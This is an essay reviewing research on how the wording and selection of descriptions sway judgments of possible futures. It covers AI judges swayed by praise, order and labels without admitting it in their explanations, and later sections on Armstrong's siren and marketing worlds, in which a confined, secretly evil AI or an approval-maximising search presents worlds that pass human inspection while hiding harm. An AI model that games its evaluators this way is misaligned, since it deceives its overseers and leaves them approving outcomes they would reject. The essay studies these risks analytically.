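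Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, recruited 750 people to screen job candidates with the help of an AI recommendation worded positively, negatively or neutrally. The wording had no significant influence on their decisions. But the participants could also see each candidate's grades and work experience, whereas someone evaluating a future usually has only the description.

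The choice of words can matter far more than the disease problem would suggest. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether their country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. When Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment, the effect was about three times as large as the original (1.96 against 0.65). They also repeated the question about communist journalists, this time with North Korean ones. Asking first about the participants' own reporters had a smaller effect, raising support by 0.30. That effect was significant in only 36% of the samples, so an experimenter with about a hundred participants could easily have missed it.

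### Whether the disease problem holds the facts fixed

The statement "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. A reader can work out that they die, but the description of the gamble gives both possible outcomes, while that of the certain programme gives only part of its one outcome. Kühberger argues that this mismatch produces much of the effect. When Druckman (2001) described the certain option as 200 people saved and 400 dead, the effect disappeared. Other experimenters have made it grow, vanish or reverse by adding or removing half of an option's description.

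Omission only partly explains the framing effect in the disease problem, so always stating both the good and bad outcomes may not be enough to avoid it. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested 81 versions of the choice, built from 18 descriptions of the options, on samples of 906 and 521 people. Whether a description mentioned good outcomes, bad ones or both explained a substantial part of people's choices, but a considerable framing effect remained once the versions were balanced.

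In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026), DeKay repeated the work with a sample of 1,697 people that closely matched US census data. This time 477 of them chose between completely described options, and the earlier effects all reappeared. Describing the options completely is therefore an easy precaution that probably reduces the framing effect without removing it.

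People judge a description as it is worded, without first translating it into a neutral form. Tversky and Kahneman contrast this with vision, which corrects for viewing conditions, so a white plate still looks round and white from an angle in dim light. No comparable process converts "400 will die" into "200 will live" before a person reacts.

### Lists, comparisons and stories

Splitting one item into several can make people give it more weight. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked people to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other participants judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%.

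*Support theory* explains this by attaching a strength of evidence, or support, to the description of an event instead of to the event itself. If *s(A)* is the support for description *A*, the judged probability of *A* as against *B* is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

When *A* covers the same cases as "*A*₁ or *A*₂", the theory assumes that

$$s(A) \;\le\; s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2) \;\le\; s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

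Naming the parts reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid. Tversky and Koehler call this *unpacking*.

The theory concerns how likely people think something is, but splitting can also affect how much they care about it. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people gave an attribute more weight when it was split into several. In the six-feature future, the evaluator scores "machines record every conversation" at −4. Suppose the describer instead lists recordings at home, at work and in the doctor's surgery, and the evaluator scores each at −2. The total for the future falls from +1 to −1, although the original sentence already implied everything on the list. A describer who wanted approval could split health in the same way, naming the diseases one at a time.

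The number of futures an evaluator sees at once also matters. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the torn one and $19 for the other. People who saw only one offered $20 if it was the torn one and $24 if it was the one that looked like new.

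Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 is a lot of entries for a music dictionary, so the number hardly affects their offer until they see a dictionary with more, whereas they can tell that a torn cover is a defect without a comparison. Many features of a future are also hard to judge alone. An evaluator who reads that a society faces a 0.2% yearly risk of collapse may have little idea whether to be alarmed, while a sentence about empty playgrounds has an immediate effect. The same 0.2% would look terrible beside a second future with a risk of 0.02%.

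Showing futures side by side is not always better, because a comparison can draw attention to differences that would barely affect the people living in either future, who will experience only that one. The describer also has to choose the alternative, and an unattractive one could make a mediocre future look good.

Format can affect a judgment even when there is only one thing to judge. In *Describing Health States*, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1984) asked people to value states of health from written accounts. People gave the same state different values depending on whether the account was a list of points or a narrative. Health economists use such values to compare treatments, so the choice of format could affect which treatment appears worthwhile.

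This result is a little harder to interpret than the others because a narrative gives the reader material that a list lacks. A list can state that someone is in pain and cannot work, but a narrative has to connect the two facts and tell them from somebody's point of view. There may be no way to turn a list of facts about a future into a story without adding something. A list is not neutral either, since it leaves out how the facts fit together in a person's day.

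### What a choice of words gives away

Some researchers doubt that reacting to a frame is a mistake. Sher and McKenzie, whose work Kühberger reviews, argue that a speaker's choice of words carries information, an effect they call *information leakage*. People tend to describe a thing by a property when it has more of that property than they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full probably expected it to be emptier, and someone who reports that 200 people will be saved suggests that this is better than the usual result. Listeners can therefore learn different things from logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers use them in different circumstances.

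This extends the sophisticated reading from the choice of features to the choice of words. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person may rationally value an act differently under two descriptions they know to be equivalent. Sher and McKenzie need only the weaker claim that the listener has learned something from the wording.

Leakage fits the framing of single attributes best. People rate beef more highly when the label gives the percentage that is lean instead of the percentage that is fat, and a shopper can reasonably suspect that a seller who mentions fat has a reason to. Kühberger cites evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product. It would if the label were a hint about quality, because a hint matters less to someone with direct experience, which an evaluator cannot have of a future.

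Leakage can also explain part of the effect in the disease problem, where "saved" suggests a good result and "die" a bad one. It explains the choices between cancer treatments less well, because both treatments appeared in the same frame. Any recommendation implied by counting survivors would apply equally to surgery and radiation.

A hint about the experimenter's opinion does not explain the results for the two gambles on one page. The same people saw both choices, and no such hint could make losing $760 better than losing $750.

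Unpacking is a mixed case. People may infer that heart disease is common because the question names it, but they should then lower their estimate for the remaining causes to match. The total shows that they did not lower it enough. In Hsee's experiment, people who see both dictionaries learn that 10,000 entries is not many, but they learn this from a fact about the other dictionary, not from anyone's choice of words.

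Even where leakage explains an effect, the evaluator benefits only if the describer chose its words for the reasons people usually have. The experiments assigned the "saved" and "die" wordings at random, so people who read "saved" had no basis for inferring that 200 was a good result. An AI describer may have learned its wording from human writing, in which case the usual inferences might hold, or from training that rewarded approval. In the second case, an evaluator who read "half full" could infer that evaluators like the phrase but couldn't infer anything about what to expect from the glass.

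### AI judges

Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers, and a tester can show a model two versions of the same case without it remembering the first. Tests so far suggest that these models also show framing effects, some larger than those in people, so replacing the human evaluator with one may not solve the problem.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave AI agents a request, such as sending an email to 120 people, and had them pick one of two software tools after reading descriptions of both. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance.

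The clearest violation of invariance came from order. When the two descriptions were identical, both models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an earlier exploratory study with two neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool only 21% of the time, while all the other models favoured it. Order stopped affecting nano's choice when one tool plainly did not cover the region or language the request needed. Order, like the selection of features, seems to matter most when a choice is closely balanced.

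Wang combined four kinds of praise, using phrases such as "world-class", and raised a tool's share of picks by 43 or 44 points. A checkable specification did about as well as a single superlative. Adding praise isn't strictly rewording the same facts, but Wang used a script to make sure the phrases contained no numbers or claims about what the tool could do.

The praise also led to plain errors. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, nano picked it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with praise. For mini, the figures were 0% and 21%.

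Layout also made a difference, mainly by weakening the effect of the praise. When the weaker tool was praised, nano picked the capable one 49% of the time with the limits in ordinary sentences and 75% with them in labelled fields. Without any praise, the figures were 84% and 88%. Warning the agents that some tools came from commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

Wang calls the main results provisional, because independent ratings of the praise phrases are not yet complete, and much stronger models than these two now exist. Picking an email tool is also simpler than judging a future. A judge of futures might do worse, because a future seldom has a single limit that settles the matter.

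Other researchers vary the wording of a question. In *DeFrame* (2026), switching between positive and negative framings substantially changed how much social bias the models' answers appeared to contain. *FramingQA* (2026) introduces a test in law, medicine, finance and robotics in which each question names either the right answer or a wrong one. The test is meant to detect models that reason from a false assumption in the question, a different fault from tailoring answers to please the person asking.

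Labels can also sway a judge. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models compared pairs of answers, and the researchers swapped the labels to measure their effect. GPT-4o preferred creative writing dated 2025 to writing dated 1950, and its preference shifted by 16 points when the researchers swapped the dates. Google's Gemini shifted by 4 points. Both models favoured answers labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by a language model. This is a kind of leakage, since a date or an author can be a useful clue in ordinary life, but here the labels had no connection with the text.

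People who relied on such a judge might not detect the influence by reading its reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), swapping the dates on answers to everyday questions shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, and none of its written explanations mentioned the dates. Two other models sometimes acknowledged the dates, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

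## What people imagine when a description is incomplete

Evaluators have to guess at whatever a description leaves out, so they are partly judging a future they imagined themselves. People tend to err by giving too much weight to whatever the description mentions and by filling in the rest from the present or from a story they already know.

### The focusing illusion

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) wanted to know how well people can predict how a changed climate would affect the well-being of future generations. They tested this using two American regions with very different weather. Of 1,993 students at universities in the Midwest and southern California, some rated their satisfaction with their own lives from −5 to +5. The others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at another of the universities. The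 table gives the average rating for California minus the average for the Midwest.

| Who gave the ratings | Life overall | Climate | Cultural opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students rating their own lives | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0.10 |
| Midwesterners rating a similar student | 0.57 | 3.12 | 1.27 |
| Californians rating a similar student | 0.64 | 2.45 | 2.12 |

Students in both regions expected Californians to be happier with their lives. Californians were happier with their climate, but no happier with their lives. Schkade and Kahneman call this error the *focusing illusion*, in which people judging a whole give too much weight to the part they are attending to. Someone comparing the two regions thinks about sunshine, but someone who lives in California mostly thinks about work, money and friends. The predicted gap in life satisfaction disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much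 satisfaction students expected people to get from the winter weather.

Students may rate their lives by local standards, so there might be a real difference despite the equal scores. But the illusion also appears when people judge only themselves. In an earlier study that Schkade and Kahneman describe, students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. Mentioning a topic is not always enough to produce the illusion, though. Schkade and Kahneman told half their participants that the survey was about climate, with no visible effect on students' ratings of their own lives.

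People who know a way of life firsthand seem to picture it more accurately. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never known a paraplegic thought bad moods outnumbered good ones, by 43% to 32%, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought good moods outnumbered bad ones, by 53% to 20%. An evaluator can't know anyone who lives in the future, so they have to imagine that life, as the first group of students did.

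The focusing illusion could change a verdict even if the evaluator knew everything. Suppose a description gives all six features of the invented future but dwells on the rulers nobody can remove. If the evaluator therefore counts that feature a quarter more heavily, the total falls from +1 to −0.25 and they reject the future.

Whether the heavier weight is a mistake depends on what the evaluator is judging. People in that future may rarely think about the machines that record them, just as Californians rarely think about the sun. In that case, an evaluator who scored the recordings at −4 because they expected everyone to be miserable would be wrong, but not one who objects to the recordings whether or not anyone minds them.

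### Filling the gaps from the present and from stories

When people have no description of the long-run future, they seem to assume that it will be much like today. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans how good the future would be if humanity did not go extinct. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "about as good as the present world", the average answer was 4.48. Participants who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse.

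For other subjects, people fill in the missing details with a familiar story. Humanity could go extinct painlessly, for instance if people gradually stopped having children. But when Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, most participants assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and caused great suffering. Between 66% and 70% of people in three American and Chinese samples called extinction bad. The suffering they imagined may partly explain that judgment, since participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they tended to call even a painless one bad.

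People also have a standard story about technological progress. *Lay people expect social modernization will bring more societal well-being* reviews research that found people expect their societies to become more competent over time, but less warm and less moral. The paper compares this expectation to the film *Blade Runner*, in which astonishing machines exist alongside a cynical and broken society. A describer who lists only technical achievements may therefore lead evaluators to imagine cold, selfish people.

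Character may be what people care about most in a future society. In *Collective futures* (2013), Bain, Hornsey and colleagues ran eight studies with 595 participants. Each participant imagined society in 2050 after one change, such as relaxed abortion laws, legal marijuana or success against climate change. They then estimated how else that society would differ from today's in its crime, inequality, technology, values and the character of its people. Only the guesses about character were consistently linked to support for the change. Participants who expected a warmer and more moral society were more willing to act or vote for the change now.

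Participants in this study imagined the traits themselves, so the study does not show what happens when a describer supplies them. Participants may also have predicted a kinder society because they already favoured legal marijuana, rather than the reverse. However, there is some evidence that supplying a description can increase support for the future it describes. In *Visioning Sustainable Futures* (2024), people who read a positive account of an ecological society in 2050 became more willing to act to bring it about. *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action* reports that support for a sustainable future rises when people hear about side benefits such as stronger communities.

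None of the good features of the six-feature future is about how people treat one another. If neighbours in that future look after each other's children, a describer who wanted approval could say so, and might win more approval that way than by adding another sentence about medicine.

### Extinction with and without a future to lose

Schubert and his colleagues also tested what happens when a description fills a gap for people. They asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Almost everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst, but the researchers wanted to know whether the difference between the first and second is bigger than the difference between the second and third. If losing the last 20% is worse than losing the first 80%, extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because it also ends everything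 humanity might have gone on to do.

Different participants read different versions. One was about zebras instead of people, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. In the last version, if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many of the people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order judged extinction uniquely bad.

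| Version | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| A very good long-run future | 77% | 67% |

Participants could have worked out most of the reminder for themselves, yet it doubled the share in both countries. It may have corrected a false assumption for some people, perhaps that humanity could never recover from losing 80% of its members. For others, it probably just drew attention to the future. Stating how good that future would be raised the share by another 27 or 28 points.

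Seventy-one people who regard reducing the risk of extinction as the most important cause answered the same question. Among those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad without a reminder, and 95% did after reading about the very good future. The groups were small and the difference was not significant. Presumably these people had already thought about humanity's long-run prospects, so what the short description left out affected their judgments less.

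Filling a gap in a description changes a verdict only if the verdict depends on what was missing, so people's beliefs can change while their verdict stays the same. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among people who had first considered the death of a city of one million, it was 9.5%. Yet both groups gave almost the same answers when choosing between spending on extinction risks and spending on healthcare or education. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in weighing probabilities against stakes also left people's priorities unchanged.

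### Polls about futures with AI

Polls on AI show how many people hold both a favourable and an unfavourable picture of it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, gave 2,000 American adults a short account of AI systems that far exceed the best human performance. Of the respondents, 66% called abundance and an end to scarcity a good reason to build such systems, and 66% called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to, so at least 32% accepted both reasons. A description that mentions only one feature could remind these people of either the abundance or the risk of extinction.

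A general question can also get a gloomier answer than a specific one. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults, only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, but 57% expected a positive effect on medical research. When asked about the country as a whole, people were evidently thinking about things other than medical research.

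Both polls put all their questions to the same people. Split-sample polls, which give different versions of a question to different people, are better for measuring what a description does. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a forum post about polls of Americans that began in 2025, comes close to this. It reports the answers to three versions of a question about a world without scarcity:

| Version | In favour | Opposed |
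|---|---|---|
| Everyone works on whatever they like and lives well, and robots do the rest | 51% | 25% |
| Magic supplies the goods, and nobody loses anything | 38% | 34% |
| Everyone earns ten times as much, after inflation | 39% | 19% |

The writer had expected at least 80% support and added the magic to rule out fears about AI taking jobs, but support fell. Readers of the post suggested several explanations, including that people may distrust an offer that sounds too good to be true, as they would a genie who grants wishes and then twists them, or may imagine that life without necessary work would be empty. These results are weak evidence because the three versions describe different worlds and it is unclear whether each version went to a random group.

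Addressing the concerns that evaluators name may not change their verdict. Another pair of questions in the post asked people whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health. In the first version, 66% said yes, and the main worries people wrote down were overpopulation and inequality. The second version stipulated that these problems were solved, but the answers hardly changed. Either the worries people gave were not their real reasons, or they did not believe the stipulation.

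### Why utopias repel readers

A full and vivid account of a good future may not win over people who fill gaps with cold societies and hidden catches. Writers have tried such accounts for centuries, and the results tend to put readers off. Karnofsky gives three reasons in *Visualizing Utopia*. A utopia sounds dull because it lacks conflict and challenge. It sounds homogeneous because it is hard to describe a world of people who all live very differently. And it sounds alien because anything too unlike the present makes many readers uncomfortable.

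When a described future seems homogeneous, readers are probably filling a gap again. A writer has room to describe only one family's day, in which they garden in the morning and sing together in the evening. Readers assume that everybody lives this way and that somebody must be enforcing it, which is why Karnofsky finds that such descriptions sound totalitarian. But people in this future may be free to do whatever they like, and the family may garden because they enjoy it.

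*icely's shortform* quotes Karnofsky's view that a utopia built on the abstract idea of choice is hard to picture, while a concrete one risks seeming dull, homogeneous and alien. Leaving out the gardening and saying that everyone is free to choose how to live could therefore avoid the second problem but create the first. In icely's summary, Karnofsky suggests describing a range of utopias, from today's world with a few specific changes to radically different ones. This probably makes a strange future easier to picture, but it would also make a bad future easier to accept if the describer could find a series of small enough steps towards it.

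Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, goes further than Karnofsky in his 2009 essay *Eutopia is Scary*, arguing that a truly good future should frighten us at first. A visitor from a past century would admire much about the present but find some of it horrifying, including some things we regard as moral progress. We have no reason to think our own moral views are final, so a future that shocked nobody alive today would probably have kept all our present mistakes.

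### Today's world, described in 1700

Imagine a devout English farmer in 1700 who must approve or reject today's world. One describer tells him that about 96 of every 100 children live past age five, that smallpox no longer exists, and that most people can read. The describer adds that a labourer's family in England can eat meat and white bread all winter, and that a mother can talk to her son across the ocean as if he were in the room.

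Another describer tells him that England has a king who does not govern. Most of the king's subjects stay away from church on Sundays, and the law lets them mock God. A wife can end her marriage without accusing her husband of anything, and about half of all children have unmarried parents. Many old people spend their last years among paid strangers. A few governments keep weapons that can each destroy a city.

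Both accounts are true, but the farmer would probably approve the world in the first and reject the world in the second. He would also be wrong about much of both. After the first account, he might picture his own village with healthier children, a full church and a ruling king, and approve a world that does not exist. After the second, he might reason that people who do not fear God will rob and kill each other freely, though killings were more common in his England than in ours.

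If his horror at the empty churches eased when he learned this, it must have rested partly on a wrong picture, which one more sentence in the description could have prevented. Other parts of his reaction might fade only after a year of living here, without him learning anything he would have thought relevant in 1700. Those parts would look like a response to strangeness. He might also have all the facts, be used to the place, and still believe that mocking God is wrong even if it harms nobody. He would then have different values from most people in England today, and further description would be unlikely to change his mind.

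These explanations are hard to separate in practice, because living somewhere affects all of them together. The year in modern England would correct the farmer's false beliefs, as knowing a paraplegic seems to correct people's beliefs about paraplegics. It would also make the place familiar, and it might change his values. If he approved afterwards, we would say he had learned better, but his neighbours in 1700 would say we had corrupted him. We would face the same doubt about an evaluator who spent a long time in a simulated future.

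Even his initial horror is weak evidence about whether the future is good. Suppose 90% of good distant futures and 95% of bad ones would horrify an evaluator. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that a future is good, and then finds it horrifying, should lower that confidence only to about 49%. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a reason not to reject a future just because it is frightening, but not a reason to approve one. The evaluator learns more by asking what exactly frightens them, because they can check a specific fear, such as that the streets are full of murderers, against the facts.

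Some disagreements persist even when a description is very long. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson spends several hundred pages describing a society of "ems", human minds copied from scanned brains and run on computers. Because ems are cheap to copy, their wages fall to roughly what it costs to run them, and most of them work most of the time. Some readers find this world horrifying, while others see an enormous number of lives worth living. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends a short story that makes heavy use of digital people and expects it to sound like a utopia to some readers and a dystopia to others.

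Hanson's readers all have the same facts but may picture different things when they read that an em works nearly all day. One may imagine an exhausted clerk, and another a craftsman absorbed in a task. More detail about how the ems feel could make these pictures more alike. It would not resolve the objection of a reader who already pictures contented ems but objects that employers selected them for their contentment.

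## Choosing futures because their descriptions win approval

A describer who chooses which features to mention or how to word them doesn't change the future being described. But a system that searches many possible futures for the one whose description evaluators will like best can change the future itself to suit the description.

Suppose a rule requires every description to report truthfully on health, lifespan and wealth, in fixed wording. The describer then can't slant a description by choosing what to include or how to word it. But a system that searches for the future with the highest-scoring description will still favour futures that do well on those three features, whatever happens to privacy or self-government. If recording every conversation makes households even slightly richer, the system will favour recording them all.

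### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong described this danger in 2014 in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He begins with an AI system that is secretly evil but tightly confined. It can only design future worlds and present them to people, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve a world, the plan goes ahead. The confinement forces the system to carry out these steps honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds to present.

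A system that aimed to maximize suffering but needed human approval would present what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, which seems irresistibly attractive but hides something hideous. People judge a world by what he calls their *inspection criteria*: their values, the questions they ask, the measurements they take, and any tricks they have for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are far simpler than a universe, so the system can look for a world that passes every check and fill the unchecked parts with as much suffering as possible.

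A siren world need not look pleasant at first. Armstrong imagines falling for one that seems complicated, wrong and frightening, with a hint that there is more to it. As he explores it, he seems to understand his own values better, and every doubt leads to a new insight. An evaluator who has read Yudkowsky on why a good future should frighten us might be easy to fool, because they could take their early fear as a promising sign.

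Armstrong then drops the assumption of an evil AI. Siren worlds are possible futures whether or not anyone designs them, so a search through all possible futures for the one people like best would also find them. He considers the hopeful reply that being happy is easier than faking happiness. On this view, genuinely good worlds may be more common because a siren world needs machinery to conceal its suffering, so one of the good worlds might rank first.

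Armstrong thinks the top place will probably go to a *marketing world* instead. Every part of such a world serves to impress the inspector, though nobody has hidden any evil in it. People in a truly good world don't constantly display their happiness in case someone is watching. Armstrong compares independent, happy people with puppets whose controller can make them do anything or appear to feel anything. The controller can get a higher score on whatever scale the inspector uses. A marketing world may therefore be terrible without anyone intending it, because real freedom and happiness get in the way of a perfect display.

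Extra checks only change which worlds the search favours. If evaluators read a summary, run an automated test and then look briefly for themselves, the search will favour worlds that pass all three. Armstrong treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reader of the post suggested calling it *overfitting*, the machine-learning term for a model learning accidental patterns in its data. Armstrong replied that the system has fitted the wrong target, approval rather than goodness, and that it might need less data to seduce us than to create a good world. If he is right, collecting more examples of what people approve would not solve the problem.

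The reader who suggested overfitting also objected that nobody has the computing power to search through whole universes. Armstrong answered that people may well ask an AI system to simulate the results of its choice, which they would then glance at and approve or reject. A system also doesn't have to inspect futures one by one. If its designers built it to propose whatever people would rate highest, it would aim for that rating from the start and put far too much effort into making the world look good.

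The search that worried Armstrong goes back to Paul Christiano's work on *indirect normativity*, Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI system a goal by describing a process that would work it out instead of stating it directly. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offered what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it an adequate solution to controlling AI. His *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a world as how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. A system that maximised this value would look for worlds that produce a favourable judgment, and a siren world might produce one.

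In a comment on Armstrong's post, Christiano objected that his own proposal used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and human brains, not to look for good worlds. He also asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. This is a good defense of a design whose judge has almost unlimited time to think. It doesn't help a person reading a description, because the system proposing futures will probably be much better at searching than that person is at judging.

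### Whether the best-looking future is a bad one

Several readers thought Armstrong had shown less than he claimed. The future that scores highest on the evaluator's criteria is probably not the best possible future, but that does not make it worse than one picked at random. Suppose one die roll determines how good a future's visible features are, and a separate roll determines how good its hidden features are. If the evaluator picks a future because its visible roll is a six, its hidden roll still averages 3.5. If they instead accept any future with a visible roll of at least four, the visible average drops from six to five and the hidden average does not rise.

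The danger therefore depends on how the hidden features are related to the visible ones, and some of them may improve together. One reader argued that a car designed for speed, efficiency and durability won't be shaped like a brick, even if nobody mentions aerodynamics, because a brick would be slow. The reader thought that wealth, education, liberty and equality are connected in the same way, so a society that did as well as possible on most of them would also have the others. Armstrong replied that resources are finite. Many worlds may have plenty of both a listed feature and an unlisted one, but the world with the most of the listed feature is unlikely to be among them. For example, he said, asking for as few abortions as possible could produce a world where nobody conceives.

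The car example works because aerodynamics is a means to speed. Self-government is not obviously a means to long life, and elections take time and money that could go to medicine. Selecting futures for long life would preserve hidden features that long life depends on, but lose those that compete with it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a reason for caution about descriptions that list means as well as ends. In its main example, a system can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final one, which brings a large reward but commits the system to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the system can collect even a twentieth of the final reward by staying at the intermediate goal, it earns more on average by never moving on. Similarly, an evaluator who gives some credit for new hospitals as well as for health could end up with a future that keeps building hospitals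 and neglects the patients.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when features of the world compete for limited resources. A person cares about *L* features, but an AI system's score depends on only some of them. More of any feature is better, but it uses up a limited resource, such as money or attention. Formally, a state of the world *s* is possible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* rises with every feature, and each feature *k* has a floor *b*ₖ below which it cannot fall. The system keeps changing the world until its score can go no higher.

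If the world settles into a final state *s*\*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every omitted feature ends up at its floor:

$$s_k^* = b_k \quad \text{for every feature } k \text{ that the score omits}$$

As long as some of an omitted feature remains, the system can raise its score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources for a listed feature. This answers the readers' objection when omitted and listed features compete for resources, because the future that scores highest on the listed features also has the least of the omitted ones.

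To see how much value this loses, suppose a society has 16 units of resources to divide among four features, and the value of the result is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. Each extra unit given to a feature then adds less value than the one before. The description reports two of the features.

| Units on each described feature | Units on each hidden feature | Visible score | True value |
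|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.47 | 7.94 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.90 | 7.73 |
| 7 | 1 | 5.29 | 7.29 |
| 8 | 0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

Moving from the even split to the next row raises the visible score by 0.47 and lowers the true value by only 0.06. The last move raises the visible score by 0.37 and lowers the true value by 1.63. An evaluator who saw only the visible score would think the society was improving at every step.

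Search helps from some starting points, though. If the society began with one unit on each described feature and seven on each hidden one, its true value would be 7.29, and the search would raise that value until the split was even. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar pattern in an example about a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score the system only on revenue and engagement. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Scoring the system on any other pair of the four measures also ends in a loss.

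The loss in the table is limited because no feature can fall below zero. Another theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. For every level of value *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* must be *compact*, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. At least one omitted feature must also have a low enough floor. If both conditions hold, maximising any fixed score that omits a feature will eventually drive the true value below *u*, however low *u* is. If the set is not compact for some *u*, a system could maximise some incomplete score while the true value kept returning to *u* or above.

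The result can be much worse if we replace the square roots in the example with base-2 logarithms. The even split is still worth 8, with 4 of it visible. But if the system leaves a hundredth of a unit on each hidden feature, the visible score is 6.00 and the true value is −7.3, which keeps falling as the hidden amounts shrink. The square root suits something people can live without, such as parks, while the logarithm suits something like food, without which little else is worth having. Searching with a description that omits something like food is therefore far more dangerous than searching with one that omits something like parks.

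A stronger search can also disappoint without making any hidden feature worse. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a nearly perfect world is hard to improve further, whereas exploiting an evaluator's biases stays about as hard as before. Suppose that spending *g* units on real improvements makes a future worth √*g*, and that each unit spent on flattering the evaluator adds 0.1 to how good the future looks. The search will spend the first 25 units on improvements, because up to that point they raise the apparent value faster, and the rest on flattery, which produces a marketing world but not a hell. With 100 units, the future is worth 5 but appears to be worth 12.5. With 1,000 units, it is still worth 5 but appears to be worth 102.5, and it would have been worth about 32 if every unit had gone to improvements.

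### Lower bars and shorter searches

Armstrong's main remedy is to search less hard. A future could count as acceptable if evaluators would judge it pretty cool or really great, and the system could then pick an acceptable future at random. He expects this to turn out well because siren and marketing worlds must meet very specific criteria and are therefore rare.

A lower bar leaves resources over for the features that nobody listed, but it doesn't make the system use those resources well. In the 16-unit example, suppose evaluators accept any future with a visible score of at least 4. The system can reach that score by spending eight units on the described features. The future is then worth 8 if the other eight units go to the hidden features, but only 4 if they are wasted, which is less than the 5.66 that the hardest possible search would have produced.

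People might do so, however. A reader who disagreed with Armstrong suggested that he was really imagining a random choice among *plausible* acceptable futures. People have helped to shape most plausible futures, and they look after many things that no description mentions. This seems to be the best argument for accepting a good-enough future, but it gets weaker as AI systems do more of the shaping.

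Armstrong also suggests searching fewer futures. Suppose one future in a thousand is acceptable, one in a million is a siren world, and siren worlds always rank above all other futures. The table shows how the search turns out under these assumptions.

| Futures searched | Finds nothing acceptable | Picks an acceptable future | Picks a siren world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
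| 1,000 | 36.7% | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

With these made-up figures, ten thousand is a good number of futures to search, but a million is far too many. We don't know the real figures, so we don't know when to stop searching. A reader therefore proposed taking the first future that passes, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. The chance of approving a siren world is then about one in a thousand, however long the search takes.

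All of this assumes that siren worlds are rarer than good ones. Another reader doubted this, because an AI system meant to be benevolent but designed slightly wrong might create a world that looks like a siren world, and there are more ways to get such a system wrong than right. If there were ten of these futures for every good one, the first to pass would be bad 91% of the time. The remedy also requires that the futures be drawn fairly. If a malicious describer chooses them, it can offer only siren worlds, and the height of the bar hardly matters.

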